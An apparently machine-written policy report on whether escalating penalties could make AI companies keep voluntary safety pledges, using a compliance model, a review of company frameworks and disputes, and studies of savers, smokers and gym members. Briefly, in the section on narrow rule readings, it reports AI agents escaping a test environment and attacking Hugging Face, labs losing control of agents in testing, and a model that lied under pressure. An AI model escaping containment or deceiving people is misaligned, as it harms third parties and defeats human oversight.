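# When Escalating Penalties Make Voluntary AI Safety Commitments Binding

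## What a voluntary AI safety commitment is and when it binds

A voluntary AI safety commitment is a safety promise that an AI company makes without being legally required to. A company may promise to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, to protect the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) from theft, to publish its test results, or to hold a model back when the risks look too high. Much of AI policy around the world has relied on such promises since 2023. They have advantages: companies can try different ways of reaching a goal, and one promise can cover countries with very different legal systems (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*). But voluntary measures carry no penalties for companies that fall short.

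One proposed way to make voluntary AI safety commitments binding is to attach penalties that start small and grow with each breach. Fishing communities and irrigation associations have long used these graduated sanctions. Nobody has tested them on AI companies in an experiment, so the evidence comes from other settings. How far it applies to an AI company depends on what kind of promise the company has made and what would make the company keep it.

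### Kinds of pledge

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the best-known promise to a government on 21 July 2023. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists eight commitments, including security testing before release, partly by independent experts, and public reports on what the companies' systems can and cannot do. Eight more companies joined in September, when the White House described the pledges as "an important bridge to government action", and Apple followed in July 2024. Wang and colleagues note that the July 2023 text covered only models more powerful than the industry's current frontier, while the September text covered any model more powerful than the signatory's own best. Under the July wording, a company just behind the leaders could keep releasing models that the commitments did not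 cover.

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies went further on paper, promising to set thresholds for intolerable risk in advance and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises the accord as a voluntary promise of internal controls, independent audits and board oversight.

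AI companies have kept making new pledges. In November, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral promised shutdown mechanisms under President Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety, which the French safety group CeSIA criticised as toothless (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). In December, several of the same companies signed the ten Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting with King Charles III (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*).

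A safety framework is a company's own published policy on which risks it will test for and what it will do at each level of risk. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, an early example, tied stricter security and deployment measures to more dangerous capabilities. The company also said it would pause training if its models advanced faster than its ability to protect them. The company writes, interprets and can amend such a policy, and no government is a party to it. The Seoul signatories each promised a government that they would publish a framework, so a company may be committed to much the same conduct under two pledges with different audiences.

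Other promises depend on what rivals do. In the April 2025 version of its safety framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and said it would publicly acknowledge the change. In its 2018 charter, the company had promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and start helping it if that rival came close to building human-level AI first. Such conditions make a pledge harder to judge from outside, because an observer has to establish what the rival did as well as what the company did.

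### Senses of "binding"

Trump called the September accord "morally binding", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as an instruction to companies to police themselves. A promise is morally binding because breaking one's word is wrong. The signed text uses similar moral language, describing every company as "responsible for developing its own technology safely", as quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Such an obligation can have effects, but only through the actions of employees and customers, who may punish a company they think is dishonest.

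A company's promise is legally binding when a court or regulator can order the company to keep it or make the company pay for breaking it. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the government announced no enforcement mechanism for the accord. Companies do face lawsuits over harm their systems cause, but these are separate from their voluntary commitments. Duball describes a class action against OpenAI over the hacking of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The plaintiffs allege a violation of a computer-fraud statute, which OpenAI would have to obey even if it had never signed a pledge.

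From here on, this report uses "binding" in the economic sense, because that sense helps to predict what companies will do. A pledge binds when keeping it is the company's best choice at the moment when keeping it becomes costly. A legally enforceable pledge does not bind in this sense if the company expects to make $100 million by breaking it and pay a fine of only $1 million. But a pledge with no legal force does bind if breaking it would drive away customers worth more than the company would gain.

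The condition about cost matters as much as the one about best choice. If a company would have published its test results anyway because they make good advertising, its promise to publish them had no effect. Compliance when a pledge is easy to keep is therefore weak evidence that the company will comply when it is hard. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did under each commitment, partly to show whether the commitment changed their behavior. For most pledges, nobody outside the company can currently tell whether it did.

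### Two problems that a penalty may solve

Suppose a company decides in January to give its next model eight weeks of safety testing. By June the model is ready, a competitor is about to launch, and three weeks seem like plenty. Nobody has learned anything new about the risks, but the drawbacks of waiting are now immediate while the benefits are still distant. Economists call this time inconsistency, and the usual remedy is a commitment device, an arrangement people use to penalize or rule out one of their own later choices. Behavioural economists and psychologists have studied these devices mainly in individuals, such as savers who lock their money away and smokers who stake a deposit on quitting. In those cases, the person who accepts the penalty also hopes to gain from it.

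A company fits that picture imperfectly. The managers who made the promise may have left by the time it constrains the company. The company may also change its plan in June because of something it has learned since January, and holding it to the old plan would then be a mistake. A flat penalty for departing from the plan is the same whether the company learned something new or lacked the will to follow through.

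The other problem arises even among companies with perfect resolve. Suppose two companies each get 3, in arbitrary units, if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Whatever the rival does, a company gets 1 more by racing than by holding back, so both race and each gets 1 when it could have had 3. This is a social dilemma, which game theorists, and political scientists and economists who work on shared resources, have studied in fisheries, forests and irrigation systems, and in laboratory games where players can pay to punish one another.

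A penalty a little above 1 for racing would move both companies to the outcome they prefer, provided that both face it. If only one faces it, that company holds back and scores 0, while its rival races and scores 4, so neither company has a reason to volunteer for the penalty alone. But when the problem is time inconsistency, a penalty on a single company can help it stick to its own plan, whatever its rivals do.

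*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction in cataloguing what can go wrong when AI systems interact. It lists social dilemmas as a form of conflict between parties with different goals, and treats difficulty in making credible commitments as a separate factor that can prevent gains for both sides. The paper covers AI agents rather than the firms that build them, and its commitment problem is more about promises to others than plans for oneself. The two kinds of commitment problem are still closely related, because others have good reason to doubt a promise that its maker will later want to drop.

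The relevant evidence depends on this distinction. A safety framework that a company writes alone resembles a commitment device, so the savings and smoking studies are the most relevant. A pledge that six competitors sign on the same day, or one with a clause about rivals, is at least partly an answer to a social dilemma, so the evidence from fisheries is more relevant. Research on industrial self-regulation, such as chemical producers' codes of conduct, covers both problems, which makes it closer to the AI case but also harder to interpret.

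### A simple model of keeping, breaking and leaving

When a pledge becomes costly, a company can keep it, break it quietly, or leave openly, whether by withdrawing or by rewriting the pledge into something weaker. Five quantities are enough to compare these options:

- *G*, the gain from breach, such as the profit from an earlier release;
- *p*, the detection probability, meaning the chance that someone discovers the breach and can establish it;
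- *F*, the penalty for an established breach;
- *R*, the loss of reputation that comes with getting caught;
- *X*, the exit cost, meaning everything the company loses by leaving openly, including any damage to its name.

Count keeping the pledge as zero. Breaking it quietly brings in *G* and costs *F* + *R* with probability *p*, so on average it is worth *G* − *p*(*F* + *R*). Leaving openly is worth *G* − *X*. Keeping is the best choice when neither of these is above zero, which gives the condition

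*G* ≤ min[*p*(*F* + *R*), *X*]

where "min" means the smaller of the two quantities in the brackets. The pledge is only as strong as the cheaper way out of it, and making the dearer way dearer still achieves nothing.

Two invented cases show how a very large penalty can fail. In both, the company would gain $200 million by cutting its safety testing short, the penalty is $2 billion, and getting caught would cost another $100 million in reputation.

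| | Cheap exit | Weak detection |
|---|---|---|
| Detection probability, *p* | 50% | 5% |
| Exit cost, *X* | $50 million | $500 million |
| Expected cost of a quiet breach, *p*(*F* + *R*) | $1,050 million | $105 million |
| Net result of a quiet breach | −$850 million | +$95 million |
| Net result of leaving openly | +$150 million | −$300 million |
| Best choice | Leave openly | Break quietly |

In the cheap-exit case, cheating would be a mistake, but the company can instead announce that circumstances have changed, withdraw, and come out $150 million ahead. Doubling the penalty would not change its decision, because it never pays the penalty. With weak detection, leaving is too expensive, but a quiet breach has a 95% chance of going undetected. To deter the breach through the penalty alone, *F* would have to rise to $3.9 billion. Raising the detection probability from 5% to 10% would also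 deter it at the original penalty.

The model simplifies by treating the company as a single decision-maker that weighs average monetary outcomes, knows all five quantities, and chooses once. It assigns the same gain to a quiet breach and an open exit, although secrecy has its own costs and a company that has left openly can use its freedom more fully. It also assumes that a company caught in a breach stays and pays the fine. If the company can avoid the fine by resigning after it is caught, the penalty it faces falls from *F* to the cost of resigning. *G* also depends on what rivals do, as the social dilemma shows.

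Most existing pledges have an *F* of zero. The condition then becomes *G* ≤ min[*pR*, *X*], and compliance depends almost entirely on reputation. For the 2023 pledges, *p* was low as well. Wang and colleagues found that nobody had set up a mechanism to monitor them. The wording also gave no clear test of whether a company had done enough, so the researchers had to break the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators before they could score companies. They used published information, but only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish. An outsider who finds no sign that a company protects its model weights often cannot tell whether the company broke its promise or kept it without saying so publicly. The second half of the definition of *p*, being able to establish a breach, therefore depends on how precisely the promise is worded.

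Four features of a pledge change these quantities. One is escalation, which replaces the single penalty *F* with a series that starts low and rises with each breach. A first penalty that seems too small on its own may still deter a company, because a breach also brings it one step closer to a penalty large enough to matter. This works only if the company expects to have later opportunities to breach and cares about the penalties it would face then.

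Outside enforcement can raise *p*, since an auditor or inspector can find what a company would not report about itself. It also makes *F* credible. The relevant *F* is the penalty a company expects to pay, and a company that judges its own breaches can set a large penalty in its policy and then waive it. How much an outsider adds depends on the terms of the job. The six signatories of the September accord have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, but *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

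Advance notice and exit rules affect the exit cost, *X*. If a company must announce a change months before it takes effect, customers, employees and legislators have time to respond before the company benefits from it. An exit rule might make the company forfeit a deposit, or keep the old obligations in force for models already in training. The two White House fact sheets of 2023 set out no procedure for leaving, so the exit cost was whatever embarrassment a company would suffer from saying it had changed its mind.

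Exit rules matter more as the other terms improve. Suppose that in the weak-detection case leaving cost $150 million instead of $500 million. Once the penalty passed $2.9 billion, the company would withdraw rather than cheat. The public would at least know that the company had withdrawn, but the safety testing would still not happen.

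## How well AI companies have kept their safety commitments

The most thorough check of AI safety pledges covers the 2023 White House commitments. Evidence on later promises is less complete and consists mostly of individual accusations, many from one watchdog group. The companies dispute the main accusations.

### The White House commitments

Wang and colleagues took the wording of their 30 yes-or-no indicators from the text of the commitments. They looked for evidence on each indicator for all 16 signatories, which gave 480 pairs of company and indicator. A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator describes. Leaks, press reports and outside analyses did not count. Two of the researchers scored every pair independently and agreed on 363 of them, or 76%. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

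The average company scored 52%. OpenAI came top with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators. Apple came last with 13%, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Averages for the eight commitments varied just as widely:

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Watermarks and other signs that AI made an image or recording | 92% |
| Public reporting on what models can and cannot do | 64% |
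| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
| Security testing before release | 35% |
| Using AI on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% |

Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting model weights. (A longer version of the paper puts the overall mean at 53%. Its score table credits Palantir with full marks on weights, though its text gives Palantir zero, and that one entry would lift the average for weights to 23%.)

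All these figures measure what companies disclose, and a company may do more or less than it says. Companies have a reason not to describe how they guard their model weights, since a detailed account would help a thief. But this doesn't fully justify their silence, because at least one company published enough to earn the point for each of the three security indicators. Some signatories also build few models of their own and so have little to guard.

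Elsewhere Wang and colleagues scored generously. Their 92% for watermarks includes companies that met the commitment by default because they make no image or audio models. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84%. Meta's work with child-safety organisations earned it the point for protecting children, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there. The 52% is therefore a poor estimate of how often companies kept their commitments, and the true figure could be higher or lower.

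The companies did best on commitments that also served their business. All 16 reported what their models can do, which also helps advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic tested for every kind of risk the commitments name, and only those two had arrangements to give the government non-public information about their models. Some companies also rated themselves higher than the researchers did. Meta counted its public documents as sharing information with other companies and governments. Salesforce took credit for rewarding people who find flaws but did not specify that the rewards covered its AI systems.

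The seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69% on average, compared with 45% for the eight that signed that September. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so the head start probably explains little of the gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing business practices fitted the commitments better, and their company scores support this. Inflection, the smallest of the early signatories, scored 37%, which is typical of the later group. The other six, all members of an AI safety industry association called the Frontier Model Forum, averaged 74%. Most of the first signatories were large developers that already did much of what they were promising, so signing early probably did not make them keep their promises better.

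### Frameworks that came late or never

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 promised to publish a safety framework, and an outsider can check in minutes whether they have. Sixteen companies signed at first, and four joined later. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025), METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, counted twelve companies with a published framework. The other eight signatories had not published one. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out that these eight included all three Chinese signatories, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. The other five were IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung and the Technology Innovation Institute of Abu Dhabi.

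Some of the eight may have seen no point in a framework because they were not building models near the frontier. That reason can hardly apply to Mistral and Zhipu, which compete with the leading developers.

Elon Musk's company xAI met the promise six months late. In February 2025, when its framework was due, it published a draft made up largely of placeholders. A fuller version followed in August, according to Gallagher in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Gallagher writes on behalf of the Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks how AI companies change and break their safety policies. The Midas Project is the source of most of the accusations below, and because it looks for breaches, its cases are weak evidence of how often companies follow their rules.

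### Rules that companies read narrowly

The best-documented dispute concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released on 5 February 2026. OpenAI treated it as its first model with "High" cybersecurity capability, which triggers extra safeguards under the company's main safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). These include safeguards against misalignment, in which a model acts contrary to its developers' intentions. OpenAI must have them in place before it uses a model with this level of capability internally on a large scale.

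OpenAI released the model with the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a report on its testing and safeguards. The company acknowledged there that it monitored internal use only after the fact, which would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards against misalignment. It also said it had "recently realized" that the wording of its framework was ambiguous. It had intended these safeguards only for models that combine High cybersecurity capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI saw no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability, but said it lacked a robust test for it and had relied on substitutes.

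The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking both its promise and California's SB 53, which has required large AI developers to follow their own frameworks since January 2026. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI said it was confident in its compliance. The company also said that the model had completed its full testing and governance process and that its internal Safety Advisory Group had confirmed the finding on autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and saw no ambiguity. California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

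On the text alone, the critics have the better case, because the words about autonomy are in the column on risks and the column on safeguards contains no such condition. OpenAI's reading has some support elsewhere in the framework, which lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a potential response under the heading of long-range autonomy. But the exemption depended on the model lacking an ability that OpenAI could not measure well. The company also announced its interpretation on the day of the release, so no one could object beforehand.

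OpenAI followed the part of the rule that covers misuse by outsiders. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests and added a system that monitors conversations. Testers spent more than 3,500 hours trying to defeat that system. The disputed part of the rule would have restricted OpenAI's own use of the model.

Events that summer made the disputed safeguards look more important. In July, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. In August, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and began rewriting its framework, eWeek reported in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Safeguards against misalignment are meant for events like the July escape, although nobody has shown that obeying the February rule would have prevented it.

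California sued OpenAI in November under unfair-competition and nuisance law. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and maintains that it learned of the July attack only when Hugging Face reported it.

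Google faced a similar accusation over Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer on hard problems. Google has promised to run new safety evaluations whenever an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 it released an updated Deep Think that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Gallagher reports that the Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Google later said that it had also run further safety evaluations and that the results supported the release.

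The following week Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had a separate safety report. The Midas Project inferred that Deep Think had already been running on this new model, which would mean that people used it for seven days while Google cited tests of its predecessor. Google did not confirm this in the exchange Gallagher describes. A score that more than doubles is hard to call anything but a material increase, so the promise to evaluate very likely applied. But Google says it did evaluate the update, and the promise as Gallagher quotes it does not mention publishing the results. If both are right, Google did what its rule literally required, but outsiders could not verify it.

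In its August 2025 framework, xAI set an unusually clear limit. It would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of whether models knowingly make false statements under pressure. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher objects that the risk of losing control may be greater with coding models because they act with less supervision. The next model in dispute, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just inside the limit.

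The Midas Project classes the Grok Code Fast 1 release as ignoring a rule. The release could also count as a narrow reading, since xAI gave a reason why the rule did not apply. But xAI's reading is much weaker than OpenAI's, because OpenAI could point to words in its framework that supported its interpretation.

### A rule that OpenAI appears to have ignored

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second safety framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company's practices meet legal requirements such as SB 53. OpenAI committed to assessing each new model for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, where a system is no longer under human oversight. For each risk, it would place the model in one of three tiers, which would determine the protections the model needed.

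Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports the Midas Project's finding that OpenAI had published no tiers for its next three major releases: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices match the regulations.

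OpenAI had assessed these models under the Preparedness Framework. It rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the framework's highest level, and announced stronger safeguards in *Path to Astra* two days before the release. But the framework has no category for loss of control, so following it does not fulfill the newer promise. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers related matters at length, including whether the model obeys restrictions and whether it can evade monitoring. According to the Midas Project, however, it lacks the verdict an outsider would need to determine which protections OpenAI owed.

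OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately, in which case its failure was not disclosing them. Of all the cases, this one comes closest to a company simply ignoring a rule, because OpenAI's response did not claim that the releases were exempt. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) still organized its assessments by the Preparedness Framework's categories.

### Pledges that companies weakened

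Companies can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it first. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous thresholds. One reviewer called the trend a "moving goalpost". Some of the companies now make a pause depend on what competitors do. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its core commitment to pause.

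The index grades nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts give each company a letter grade for each area they cover, judging against absolute standards and deciding how much weight each indicator deserves. The institute averages the grades. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Z.ai, the Seoul signatory formerly called Zhipu, had still not published a framework. The reviewers described xAI's risk thresholds as effectively non-binding, because no procedure links crossing one to a deployment decision.

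The Future of Life Institute campaigns for stronger action against catastrophic AI risk, and Axios notes in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that several panel members share its concerns. Mistral objected that the index penalises companies whose customers can download a model and build in their own safety controls. The institute concedes that it relies mainly on public information and cannot verify what companies tell it. Four of the nine companies did not answer its survey.

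These are reasons for caution about the grades, which depend on what seven people think a company ought to do. The finding about pause pledges is more reliable because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a published policy. It also concerns companies openly withdrawing from pledges rather than breaking them.

### Vague wording, cost or the lack of a judge

Vague wording contributes to the disputes. Two researchers working with a detailed rubric disagreed on a quarter of their judgments about the White House pledges, and OpenAI's defence in February depended entirely on an ambiguity in its own text. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) assessed twelve companies' frameworks against risk-management practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the median score was about 18%. The commitments were often so loose that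 the researchers found it hard to tell whether a company had kept them.

Several companies broke even their clearest promises, which suggests that vagueness was not the main cause. A 50% limit on a named test leaves little to interpret, as does a promise to publish a framework or to assign one of three tiers. Precise wording mainly changed how companies failed. They claimed an exemption or did nothing, whereas with loose wording they argued about what the text meant.

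The burden a promise placed on a company better explains whether the company kept it. Companies reported their models' capabilities, which helps sales, but disclosed much less about security and outside testing. OpenAI applied the safeguards against misuse by its customers but contested the one that would have slowed its own work. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original framework, as describing "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, because the opposite finding could have forced a costly slowdown. Karnofsky does not believe that Anthropic gave in to this pressure.

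Some of the commitments that companies failed to keep seem to have required too little work for this account to explain the failure. Writing a framework takes a few people a few weeks, and assigning a tier to a model that the company has already tested takes less. But a published framework gives critics something to quote later, and a high tier for loss of control would have brought obligations, so the main burden may come after publication. At least one company has accepted a considerable setback. OpenAI lost time against its rivals when it paused its largest planned training run in August. However, it did so within weeks of a public incident, so it is hard to know how much the framework influenced the decision.

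The effect of lacking an independent judge is harder to assess, because in every case above the company interpreted its own rule before the release and no outsider could overrule it. This can explain why each ambiguity was resolved in the company's favour, but not why companies kept some promises and broke others, since neither kind had a judge. The record is consistent with both factors mattering. Promises come under strain when they are burdensome to keep, and without a judge the company settles the doubtful cases itself. Testing the effect of a judge would require comparing these pledges with some that have an independent one.

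The record doesn't show whether penalties work, because almost none of these pledges had one, and measuring their effect would require comparing similar pledges with and without them. Anyone could see that the frameworks promised in Seoul were missing, so the probability of detection was close to 100%, yet eight companies still judged the damage to their reputations tolerable. A fine might have changed their minds, but their conduct doesn't indicate how large it would have had to be or whether it should have grown with each month of delay.

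OpenAI's two disputes over its frameworks are a partial exception, because SB 53 was already in force. The law allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, according to Forlini. That is small for companies of this size. Gallagher puts Anthropic's annual revenue in early 2026 at almost $20 billion, which is about $1 million every half hour. If the allegations are true, the prospect of a fine did not deter OpenAI in February or in September. But it is unclear from two episodes at one company whether the fine was too small or the company never expected to pay it, and neither episode involved a penalty that rose after an earlier breach.

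## What happens when people and firms set penalties for themselves

AI companies have rarely attached penalties to their own safety promises, so the evidence here comes from savers, smokers and gym members who set penalties for themselves, and from power companies and airlines whose borrowing terms depend on meeting climate targets. These cases give some idea of how large a penalty people and firms choose voluntarily, and how often they end up paying it.

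### Why anyone would want a penalty

Setting a penalty for abandoning a plan only makes sense for a person who expects to change her mind for bad reasons. If she expects to stick to the plan, she gains nothing from the penalty, and if she might later have good reasons to change it, she would rather stay free to do so.

Economists usually model this as present bias. The person gives a payoff today its full weight and a payoff *t* periods from now the weight *βδ*<sup>*t*</sup>. The factor *δ* represents ordinary patience and is usually a little below 1, so each extra period of waiting slightly lowers a payoff's value. When *β* is below 1, it further reduces the value of all future payoffs by the same proportion. A person with a *β* of 1 makes the choice she planned when the moment comes, but with a lower *β* she may not.

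A saver with a *β* of 0.5 and, for simplicity, a *δ* of 1 can give up $100 of spending next month to get something worth $150 the month after. Today, both amounts are in the future, so she halves both and prefers to save, because $75 is more than $50. When next month arrives, the $100 is immediate, so she halves only the $150 and prefers to spend, because $100 is more than $75.

An immediate penalty of at least $25 for spending would close that gap. The penalty she picks depends on what she believes about her future self. Economists call her sophisticated if she knows her *β* will still be 0.5, naive if she thinks it will be 1, and partly naive if she expects some temptation but less than she will feel.

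| | Sophisticated | Partly naive | Naive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual *β* | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| *β* she expects | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Penalty she chooses | $25 | $10 | None |
| What she does next month | Saves | Spends and pays $10 | Spends |
| Gain compared with having no contract | $50 | −$10 | $0 |

The partly naive saver does worst because she sets her penalty too low. She expects to value the later $150 at $90, so she thinks a $10 penalty will be enough to stop her from spending. But she ends up valuing it at $75, so she spends the money and loses the $10 as well. The fully naive saver also spends the money, but she doesn't lose $10 because she saw no need for a contract.

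Delay weakens a penalty. If it falls due a month after the spending, the saver discounts it by half, as she does everything in the future, so it has to be $50 to deter her as much as an immediate $25 penalty. A penalty is also risky when something besides temptation can stop her from saving. Suppose that half the time an emergency takes her money and she owes the penalty anyway. For the sophisticated saver, the contract has an expected benefit of $25 and an expected cost of $12.50, so it is still worth signing. But a saver with a *β* of 0.1 would need a penalty of $85, which would cost her $42.50 on average. If she knows herself well, she will turn the contract down, even though her self-control problem is more serious.

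### Savers who chose the smallest penalty

John (2018), in *When Commitment Fails*, tested a model of this kind with a rural bank in the southern Philippines. The study began with 913 people who had a large expense coming up, such as school fees or house repairs. Bank staff helped them draw up a savings plan and offered them an ordinary account with a free opening balance. John randomly selected half of them to be offered a binding version of the plan. A client who accepted had to deposit a fixed sum every week or every two weeks. If she fell three deposits behind, the bank closed the account and gave a penalty to charity. She set the penalty herself, subject to a minimum of 150 or 250 pesos, depending on her savings goal. Defaulters lost between 150 and 300 pesos, roughly a day's wage.

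Of the people who heard the offer, 27% took it. By the date when they needed the money, the offer group had saved an average of 429 pesos more than the control group, which had saved 27 pesos. But 63 of the 114 clients who took the offer, or 55%, defaulted. Four-fifths of them had chosen the lowest penalty the bank allowed.

Emergencies do not explain the defaults well. Of the 63 people who defaulted, 35 stopped right after the opening deposit, whereas emergencies would have caused defaults at a steadier rate. In a later survey, people reported emergencies at about 3% a week, too few to account for the defaults. John also measured present bias by asking people to choose between earlier and later sums of money, and asked how tempted they would be to use up restaurant vouchers early. People who showed present bias but reported little temptation were especially likely to sign up and then default.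 Those who showed the same bias but reported more temptation tended not to sign up, or to choose higher penalties if they did.

These results fit the partly naive saver in the table. They are weaker evidence that bigger penalties would have worked, because John did not assign penalties at random and the measure of self-knowledge was rough. In the model, a minimum penalty helps if it is high enough to make people save or to deter those who would fail from signing up. A minimum that does neither makes failure more expensive without preventing it, and the bank's minimum may have had this effect on many of its clients.

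In a survey of similar contracts, John found that often fewer than half of the people who signed kept to the terms. One exception was a data-entry job in which workers could choose a contract that halved their day's pay if they missed a target. They met their targets 97.4% of the time. The researchers had set the large penalty, but the workers had picked their own targets and kept them modest, so either the size of the penalty or the modest targets could explain the success.

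### Smokers who staked their own money

Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, ran their experiment with another bank on the same island. They offered 781 smokers an account where they could deposit money for six months but not withdraw it. Clients who then passed a urine test for nicotine got all their money back. The bank gave the other clients' money to charity.

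Only 83 people, or 11%, signed up, and about two-thirds of clients failed the test. Twelve months after the start, the researchers gave a surprise test to everyone they could find, including a control group that had never received the offer. The offer still raised the pass rate by 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points, depending on how they treated people who did not take the test. In the control group, the rate was between 9% and 15%. Nobody stood to lose money on the surprise test, so for some people the effect outlasted the penalty. But most clients also had a weekly visit from a deposit collector, and the visits may have caused part of the effect.

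Clients chose how much to stake and could add more later. Nine in ten opened the account with the minimum of 50 pesos, about $1. By the end, those who passed had staked an average of 1,080 pesos, compared with 277 for those who failed. The penalty therefore grew with good behaviour, the reverse of a graduated sanction. The difference in stakes doesn't prove that bigger stakes help people quit, since a smoker who is already succeeding has good reason to keep paying in.

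The contract attracted smokers who were unusually keen to quit and optimistic about it, but most of them still failed. Before hearing the offer, 74% of those who later signed said they would quit within six months, compared with 48% of those who declined. Interviewers smelled cigarettes on 28% of those who signed and 46% of those who declined.

### Gym members who signed up for less exercise

Economists often take demand for commitment contracts as a sign that people know their own weaknesses. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Who Chooses Commitment?* with 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest. Each member could choose between $80 for certain and $80 only if they went to the gym at least 8 times in four weeks, and faced the same choice for 12 and 16 visits. The conditional option can never pay more than the certain one, so its only attraction should be the pressure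 to exercise. It was chosen by 64% of members for 8 visits, 49% for 12 and 32% for 16.

The researchers then offered $80 if the member went *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times. Present bias should make people exercise too little, so a contract to exercise less would not correct it. Between 27% and 34% accepted one anyway. People who accepted a contract for more visits were also more likely to accept one for fewer, and checks suggested that they had not confused the two. Carrera and colleagues think some people misjudge what such a contract is worth to them, while others like to say yes or feel they ought to.

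Other results support this. From separate questions about forecasts and payments, the researchers estimated that members' *β* averaged 0.55, while members expected an average of 0.84. A person with those two values who faced a cost of $100 now for a benefit of $110 later would think a penalty of $7.60 was enough but would actually need one of $39.50. When the researchers showed members their past attendance and told them that people at this gym tended to overestimate their visits, members became more realistic, and fewer of them signed contracts to exercise more. If members had wanted the contracts because they were aware of temptation, the information should have increased demand.

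The contracts changed behaviour. Members randomly given the $80 incentive for 12 visits made about 3.5 more visits over the four weeks. But the researchers estimate that people who chose a contract lost $8 to $19 on average, even after counting the value of the extra exercise. Many missed the threshold and lost the money, and others crammed their visits in at the end. A plain payment for each visit would have produced the same increase at a lower cost to society.

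### Companies that borrow against a target

Sustainability-linked bonds resemble corporate pledges more closely. A company borrows money from investors and promises to reach a target, most often a cut in greenhouse gas emissions, by a certain date. If it misses, the interest rate goes up for the rest of the bond's life. The company chooses the target, the date and the size of the increase, known as the step-up, and usually has an outside firm verify the result. In October 2020, for example, the Italian energy group Enel borrowed at 1% for seven years and promised that renewable sources would make up 60% of its generating capacity by 2022. The rate would have risen to 1.25% if Enel had fallen short, but renewables reached 63%.

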